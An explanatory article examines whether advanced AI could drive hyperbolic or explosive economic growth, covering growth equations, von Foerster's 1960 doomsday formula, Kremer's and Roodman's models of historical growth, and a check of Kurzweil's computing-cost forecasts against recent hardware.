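# Could Advanced AI Make Growth Accelerate Toward a Singularity? Growth Models and the Counting of Computers as Human Brains

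## What is a singularity-like growth curve?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology advances so fast that past experience offers little guide to what follows. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. Some forecasters think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could push technology and the world economy onto a curve that heads towards such a point, because machines that can do research would help build better machines, which would do research even faster. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have debated the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and much of the debate is about how growth rates change over time.

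### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over some period as a share of its size. An economy of $100 that adds $3 in a year grows at 3%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which is about 35 years at 2% a year, 23 years at 3%, and a little under 4 years at 20%.

One equation covers most of the cases that matter here:

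A' = kA^r

In the equation A' = kA^r, A is whatever is growing, such as the level of technology, and A' is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. The positive constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the size of A affects its own increase. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), which determines the three kinds of behaviour.

- With r below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets larger, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at r = ½ it rises with the square of time.
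- With r equal to 1, the growth rate is k at every size. This is exponential growth. In everyday speech the word means "very fast", but a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially.
- With r above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a finite date, the mathematical singularity.

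A quantity can reach infinity by a finite date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. Suppose r = 2, so that doubling A also doubles the growth rate, and the first doubling takes 16 years. The next doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. The total is 24 years after two doublings, 28 after three and 30 after four, always short of 32 by the length of the latest doubling. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 32 years. The starting growth rate in this example is an ordinary 3.1% a year. With weaker feedback, the singularity comes later. At r = 1.1, with the same first doubling of 16 years, it arrives after about 240 years.

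Doubling times can also shrink forever without producing a singularity. Suppose the growth rate itself doubles every 16 years, which is an example of double exponential growth. If the first doubling of A again takes 16 years, the next three take about 9.4, 6.6 and 5.2 years. Doubling times keep shrinking towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. A therefore rises ever more steeply but remains finite at every date.

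| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 64 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation A' = kA^r jumps straight from exponential to hyperbolic growth as r passes 1. Double exponential growth, the middle column of the table, needs a different form, such as A' = A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, favoured that milder form. Ord shows that if some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a steady continuation of that pattern would never reach infinity, though an observer might conclude that a singularity was coming. Noisy data could easily hide the difference between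 the columns for the first couple of decades in the table.

### What people mean by "singularity"

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The word has since taken on many meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counts nine and finds three main groups among them.

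The broadest meaning is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil mostly uses the word this way. A prediction horizon is a limit on foresight. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the term "singularity", argued that people cannot forecast a world shaped by minds greater than their own. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which systems build smarter systems until they far exceed human ability.

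These can occur separately. Machine ability that improves at a steady pace would still overtake human ability one day, and the world might then become very hard to predict, without any acceleration. One of the rarer senses in Sandberg's list is nearly the opposite of the common one. In that sense, the singularity is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, after which change slows down.

The classic statement of the intelligence explosion is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that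 man need ever make".

Good's short argument has persuaded many readers. It gives a reason to expect a sequence of improving machines, but doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each generation gained less than the one before, the sequence could level off. If each generation took as long as the last, progress might be very fast but never approach a singularity, a possibility that Ord has worked out in detail. Most of the later literature tries to supply the missing sizes and durations.

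Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among the nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. The one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. One reason for doubt is that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, and any growth that depends on resources must eventually slow to roughly that pace. Another is that a given region of space can hold only a finite amount of information.

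A growth model can be useful even if it predicts a singularity. People still use exponential curves to describe the early growth of many things that later level off, even though those curves would eventually predict absurd values. Ord argues that a hyperbola may likewise fit a long period of growth and then fail, and that something outside the model must take over by the date of the singularity.

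Much also depends on what A measures. A machine's average time between mistakes can go to infinity simply because the machine has reached 100% reliability on some set of tasks. The shape of a curve can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so those odds have improved exponentially.

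### How fast is explosive?

Because nobody can observe an infinity, economists use a threshold growth rate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20 to 30%, roughly ten times the present rate.

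The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3% a year, output grows about nineteenfold in a century, an increase that would take a little over eleven years at 30%.

These thresholds apply to the growth rate at one moment, whereas "hyperbolic" describes how that rate changes. If an economy grew at exactly 30% a year for decades, its growth would be explosive but exponential rather than hyperbolic. The growth rate in the hyperbolic example above starts at 3.1%, passes 20% around year 27, and passes 30% before year 29, when the economy is still less than ten times its original size. The double exponential curve also passes 20%, about 15 years later. Predicting explosive growth therefore requires only the early part of either curve, and objections to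 infinite output do little to weaken that prediction, since a tenfold larger economy would not violate any law of physics.

### From computers to minds to ideas

One way to argue that AI will bring such growth is to treat computers as additional people, which requires a common unit for comparing machines and brains.

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large quantities, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second when each number is stored in 16 bits. FLOP without the "/s" refers to a number of operations rather than a speed.

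A human brain equivalent is the computing power that a forecaster judges enough to match one human brain. Brains do not work by floating-point arithmetic, so the figure is always an estimate, and the number of brains a chip counts as depends heavily on it. Nordhaus took 10^18 operations per second from the literature of the time, which would make a thousand H100 chips equal to one brain. With a figure of 10^15, each chip would count as one brain. Nordhaus also warned that computing speed does not easily turn into intelligence, and described it as raw material for scientists to work with.

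The other half of the argument links the number of minds to the pace of invention. Economists express that link with an ideas production function, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

A' = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and A' is the rate at which new ideas add to it. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents.

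λ (lambda) is the parallel research penalty. It is at most 1, and a value of 1 would mean that twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. In practice people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises progress by only about 41%.

β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, the tendency of researchers to find the easy ideas first. The growth rate of technology is δ L^λ A^(−β), so with β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology advances. Suppose that β = 1 and λ = 0.5. Each doubling of technology then halves the growth rate, and restoring it takes four times as many researchers. On this account technology has kept growing steadily because the research workforce has kept growing too.

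The result changes if better technology increases L. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of the distant past, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. In the AI version, better technology makes it possible to run more artificial researchers. If L rises in proportion to A, the two powers of A combine into A^(1+λ−β), and the equation again takes the form A' = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then hyperbolic and leads to a singularity whenever λ is larger than β, even though economists designed the original equation to explain steady growth.

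A forecast of this kind of explosive growth depends on four claims all being true. First, computers must match human brains in computing power, in numbers large enough to matter beside the billions of people alive. Second, that computing power must count as minds, which means that software exists to make chips with a brain's computing power do a researcher's work. Third, more minds must produce ideas faster, by enough to outweigh both duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of discovery. Fourth, nothing else may limit output. Nordhaus observes that people cannot eat electronic output, and that most goods still take labour, energy and natural resources to make. If information is a poor substitute for those things, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering for economic growth.

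## Did population and output grow this way in the past?

The best-known search for hyperbolic growth in history was a study of world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of its size at dates from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The curve reached infinity in late 2026.

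### The doomsday equation

In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might differ because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger society could protect itself better against hunger and other hazards, and its growth rate would then rise with its size. They tried an equation of the form A' = kA^r, with A as the number of people, and the data put r at almost exactly 2. The solution is

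N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the year. Population roughly doubles each time half of the remaining time passes.

The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, but nobody could know the date that precisely. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and his paper's margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

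| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the actual population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Conventional forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s were repeatedly too low, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

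Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations (UN) figure of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. The formula gives 480 billion for the same day and no finite number for the end of the year.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster's group offered a curve for population growth but very little economics to explain it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism in which technology and population feed back on each other. The simplest version has four steps.

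1. Output Y depends on technology A, population L and a fixed amount of land, so that Y = AL^α. Because α is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per head, AL^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.
2. Output per head stays at subsistence. If people have more than they need to maintain their numbers, population grows until the surplus has gone, and if they have less, it shrinks. Holding output per head constant makes L proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes a third as a generous value for 1−α, the share of output that goes to land. Population then rises with the cube of technology, and a 1% improvement supports about 3% more people.
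3. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, which gives A' = BLA, where B is research productivity per person. This is the ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the whole population as researchers.
4. Technology now grows at the rate BL. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast, so L' = (B/(1−α))L².

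The yearly increase in population therefore depends on the square of the population's size. This is von Foerster's equation with r = 2, derived from assumptions about farming and invention.

Growth accelerates even with fairly strong diminishing returns to ideas. With the general ideas production function in step 3, population grows at a rate proportional to L^(λ−β(1−α)), so growth accelerates whenever λ > β(1−α). If λ is 1 and land's share is a third, this holds for any β below 3. The condition is weaker than λ > β, which applies when L rises only in proportion to A.

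### A million years of estimates

Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC, when perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus* were alive, to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of that period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Dropping everything before 200 BC barely changed the slope. If growth had followed that line from 1960, when the population was 3 billion, the population would have reached infinity in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

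Kremer's long-period averages show population growth speeding up before the industrial era, which suggests that era alone does not produce the result. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

The estimates also put the exponent λ − β(1−α) at about 1 or slightly higher. With diminishing returns, the exponent would be below 1 unless λ were above 1, and Kremer's own calculation gave λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 would mean that each person is more inventive in a larger population, perhaps because people can specialize. If λ is at most 1, as economists usually assume for modern research, growth accelerates more slowly in the model than in Kremer's data unless β is zero.

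Population and its growth rate could also have risen together for some unrelated reason, so Kremer looked for isolated regions that began with similar technology but different numbers of people. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created five such regions by cutting the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

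Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also matches the order of the regions much better than the magnitudes. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it needs growth per billion people to be about six times as high as in Kremer's main regression. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

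Separate evidence supports the assumption about subsistence. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that before 1500, countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer did not expect the acceleration to last. Population can grow only so fast, even when food is plentiful, but technology in his model keeps speeding up, so it eventually outpaces population and people become richer. At low incomes, extra income means more surviving children, but at high incomes people have fewer, partly because time spent raising a child means giving up more in wages. The shift from large families and short lives to small families and long lives is called the demographic transition. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, likewise built a model in which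 living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise dramatically.

World population growth peaked at 2.28% a year in 1963, three years after von Foerster's paper (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2025). The average woman had about 5.3 children then and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026). *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (IFLScience, 2026) describes an analysis suggesting that people are probably already having too few children to maintain the population. Population will keep rising for a while because so many people are young. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

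For a population of 8.3 billion, Kremer's regression line implies population growth of about 4.3% a year, five times the actual rate. TechSpot reports that adding UN data up to 2023 weakens the correlation Kremer found. The added years are a tiny part of the million-year record, but they weigh heavily in the result because they contain the largest populations.

More people may still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people. This broke the loop. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers.

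### World output since 10,000 BC

Output growth did not slow as much as population growth, because income per head kept rising. A curve that doesn't fit population might therefore still fit gross world product. In 2020 David Roodman tested this for Open Philanthropy, using estimates of gross world product that run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in constant dollars.

A plague or a depression can reduce output in later years because it leaves a smaller economy to build on. Ordinary curve fitting leaves out this effect and treats such events as brief departures from the curve. Roodman's equation adds a random shock at every moment and carries its effects forward, so one bad century can delay later growth. The equation allows the growth rate to rise with output but does not require it to.

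Roodman fitted the equation to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In another 10,000 runs starting in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

Roodman also ran a harder test, in which the equation forecast each data point using only earlier data. A good model's forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low, with no pattern over time. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and output at all four points since 1990 was low relative to them. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied, and has recently been slower and steadier. A simpler version of the curve, without the shocks, passes $500 trillion in 2037.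 Output would have had to grow by an average of 11% a year from 2019 to get there, about three times the 2025 rate.

An earlier study by two geophysicists, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), similarly put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years, for both population and output. Its model adds waves to the basic curve, and the waves come faster as the singular date approaches. Without the waves, the best fit for population gave 2078, and curves with singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. The narrow range therefore depends on the waves being real rather than noise in a small dataset.

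Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They interpreted the peak as the start of a transition to a new regime, arguing that growth in real systems slows before it reaches a singularity. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the predicted date hard to test, because a permanent slowdown would look much the same.

### One curve or three eras?

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, instead describes the same history as three eras of exponential growth, with the growth rate jumping between them. In Hanson's fit, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The last figure is far shorter than any doubling time yet observed (the most recent doubling took from 2000 to 2019) because the fit treats the move to industry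 as still incomplete.

Under this account, the growth of one era can't be used to predict when the next will begin. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 140-fold with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between one and two weeks. But two jumps are very little to generalize from, and Hanson called the pattern weak.

The two accounts differ most clearly over the farming era. A hyperbola implies that growth sped up throughout it, whereas in Hanson's model the growth rate was constant. Kremer's averages favour the hyperbola, since growth after the year 1 was twice as fast as before. But they depend heavily on one number, the population in the year 1. Kremer's source puts it at 170 million. Johansen and Sornette use about 300 million, doubling to 600 million over the next 1,600 years or so. If those figures are right, and Kremer's figure of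 4 million for 10,000 BC is too, growth averaged about 0.043% a year both before and after the year 1, with no acceleration. Von Foerster's formula gives a population of 95 million for the year 1.

Most of Kremer's figures for years before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their comment on their methods for early periods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that many of the atlas's numbers are little more than guesses and that statistical results that rely on them are unreliable.

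The output series provide little independent evidence. *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong 1998) took population from Kremer and assumed values for income per head before 1820. Angus Maddison, who compiled the other widely used series, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Population and output appear to follow the same curve before modern times largely because the population figures were used to estimate output.

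Kremer had considered errors in the population estimates. If an estimate for one date is too low by chance, growth over the following period will look too high. This makes small populations appear to grow fast, which works against the theory. Three other population datasets also showed growth rising with population. These points are a good defence against random mistakes, but a weaker one against shared assumptions, such as a common belief among historians about how many people an ancient economy could feed.

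The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data before the industrial era are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration. That seems correct for the farming era. But growth rose from below a thousandth of a percent a year among hunter-gatherers to a few hundredths of a percent among farmers and about 2% in the twentieth century, and no plausible error in the estimates would remove differences that large.

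### Extending the curve into the future

Von Foerster's curve closely fitted two thousand years of population estimates but failed about 33 years after publication. More data or better statistics in 1960 would probably not have helped, because the equation did not account for why people have children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says it was partly meant to show that people respond to their circumstances, so a projection from their past will eventually fail. The paper proposed reducing the average family to slightly more than two children, which is roughly what happened, mostly through the choices of individual families.

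The margins of error in these studies don't include the chance that their equations stop holding. In Roodman's model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Both that figure and the margin of 16 years either side of 2047 depend on the equation holding forever.

A close fit also does not show what caused the growth. Kremer showed that population data alone cannot separate the effect of more people from the effect of better technology. The same curve would appear if technology sped itself up and population followed. Kremer rejected this explanation because it implies that technology should have grown eight times faster after doubling in the postwar period, which did not happen. The distinction matters a great deal once population stops rising with output, because only technology that speeds itself up could then keep accelerating.

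Similar histories of growth can lead to different futures. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy uses up natural resources as it grows. Output accelerates for thousands of years, much as in the historical record, but then collapses before reaching infinity.

This doesn't make steady growth the safer forecast, because projecting 3% a year into the distant future is also curve fitting. That projection relies on about a century of unusually stable growth in industrial countries. A constant growth rate fits Roodman's twelve thousand years of data far worse than a hyperbola does.

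## What did Kurzweil project, and how has it turned out?

Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing rather than population or output, and his dates for human-level AI and the singularity rely heavily on that trend. His argument is a growth model with its own feedback loop. Its first major hardware forecast was for 2023, so we can now check it.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that biological and technological evolution both speed up because each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage. He added that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds its progress further. Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling every decade. If that continued, the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the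 pace of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's evidence for computing came from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. He plotted how many calculations per second each machine could do for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling about every year.

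The trend continued through five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new one continues the longer trend. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

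An appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the equations.

1. Computing power V, in calculations per second per unit of cost, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. So V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones. So W' = c₂V = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.
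3. The resources N that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, at a rate c₄. Knowledge now depends on the number of machines as well as their power, so W' = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW. The growth rate of W is c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially. This makes W double exponential.

Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to the data on past machines:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

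S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 15 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with step 3. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. If the growth rate were proportional to N, the resources going into computing would have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. They rose far more, from a few mechanical calculators to about $1 trillion a year by Kurzweil's estimate. Extra resources therefore seem to have produced much less acceleration than the model assumes. Duplicated effort and diminishing returns to ideas (λ and β in the ideas production function) would have that effect.

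### Why not a true singularity?

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil also considered W' = W^a with a above 1, which gives hyperbolic growth. He rejected it because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the data. He preferred W' = W + W log W, a version of the A log A growth that Ord discusses. Moravec's notes, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, give the solution to this equation as the double exponential exp(e^t − 1).

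The logarithm comes from an analogy with networks. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil takes the value of a network of n users to be log n for each user, and so n log n in total. But a network's value to its users differs from the speed at which knowledge grows, so the analogy offers little support for the equation. The result is also fragile, since Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm, so that W' = W(1 + log²W), brings the singularity back.

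Sandberg's main objection is that Kurzweil's equations make resources, N, grow at a fixed rate set outside the model, regardless of how knowledge, W, grows. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this, since better technology should enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. If N instead rises in proportion to W, then W' is proportional to W², which leads to a singularity. Von Foerster fitted the same equation to world population. Kurzweil's verbal description of the law, in which more cost-effective computing attracts more resources, seems to support Sandberg's version.

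Step 1 tends in the same direction. Kurzweil calls V = c₁W conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects rather than adding to them. The roboticist Hans Moravec models this multiplication in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate equal to their speed (W' = V), knowledge and speed both reach infinity at a finite date.

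A growth model can be useful even if it predicts a singularity, so Kurzweil's choice of a milder curve depended mostly on how well it fitted the data. His own idea of the singularity doesn't require growth to become infinite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the singularity a metaphor for change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

### The dates

Kurzweil projected almost the same milestones in 2001 and 2005. He expected the computing power of one human brain to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and the computing power of all human brains to cost $1,000 around 2049. In 2005 he estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, half his 2001 figure, and multiplied by 10 billion people to get 10^26 for the human race.

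Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a further calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains combined. Kurzweil placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's new machines would be a billion times more powerful than all those brains. AI Impacts finds no clear reason for choosing a billion. Machines that matched the whole human race in the early 2030s should already be very disruptive.

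Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the 1970s, and described how they changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast | Calculations per second for one brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020–2030 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |
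| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 of computing | About 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 of computing | About 2023 |

The 1974 forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. Transistor prices had been falling a hundredfold per decade, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Their computers stayed at about a million instructions per second from the 1950s until about 1990, so a trend in price does not show how much computing researchers will use.

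Moravec also expected the hardware to arrive before the intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with such computers to start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### Checking the 2023 milestone

By Kurzweil's own data, the milestone was wrong by a factor of about 80. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he put the best recent machine at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two.

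Even 130 billion may be too high. The machine was a Google AI chip that customers can rent but not buy, so its price is partly an estimate, as the reader's review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) points out. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, gives about 48 billion per dollar, which would make the shortfall more than 200-fold.

The result is similar for consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The whole card is about 120 times slower than Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, and $1,000 worth of it is about 190 times slower. The gap is smaller for shorter, less precise numbers, which cards process faster. The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds and launch prices.

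| Precision | RTX 4090 (2022), operations per second for $1,000 | RTX 5090 (2025, $1,999), operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 190-fold |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 48-fold |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 24-fold |
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^14 | 8.4 × 10^14 | 12-fold |

Low-precision speed is probably the fairer comparison. The 2001 projections assumed simple neural-network calculations that would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and many AI models run well on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. But the newer card does not narrow the gap, because it is about 27% faster than the RTX 4090 and cost 25% more at launch. Computing per dollar hardly changed in a little over two years. Raw speed also overstates the progress of recent chips. According to Stanford lecture slides from 2026, arithmetic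 is the easiest part of a chip to keep improving, and memory is falling further behind.

Over longer periods, Kurzweil's data show rapid growth but very little acceleration. *The Singularity is Nearer* says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That amount doubled every 16 months, but the formula required it to double every 12 months, which would have produced an increase of about 220,000-fold. Between 1939 and 2005, the doubling time averaged about 19 or 20 months.

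The 2024 book describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Kurzweil told Bessemer that computing per dollar had risen by the same amount every year for 80 years. That isn't quite right, because the chart is flat from 1978 to 1988, as the reader's review notes. The double exponential that set the original dates has largely disappeared.

This matters much more for the later dates than for the first one. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031, eight years later than Kurzweil projected. It will buy 10^26 in about 2076, 27 years later than he projected. At the average pace since 1939, the dates would be about 2033 and 2084.

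In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045, but he uses a lower figure for the brain, 10^14 instead of 10^16. On that figure, $1,000 did buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023, though only because the target was a hundred times lower. Kurzweil had already argued for about 10^14 in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to extracts from the book in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, so he did not invent the lower figure to save the forecast. Moravec used the same figure in the late 1990s, so his hardware forecast for 2030 came true several years early. Even with the lower figure, which puts all human brains at 10^24, the 16-month trend would not reach the milestone forecast for 2049 until about 2067.

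### Do brains belong on the chart?

Kurzweil's charts label levels of computing power with the brains of animals and people. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski accepts the hardware trend but objects to the labels. He argues that the usual defense, that an error would move a label by only a year or two, does not address whether brains belong on the chart at all.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay offers the usual defence that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the dates by relatively few years. In that essay, an error by a factor of 100 shifted them by about six years, but at the pace of the past two decades it would shift them by about nine. The 2005 appendix estimates that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more than matching what the brain does. That would add about 13 more years.

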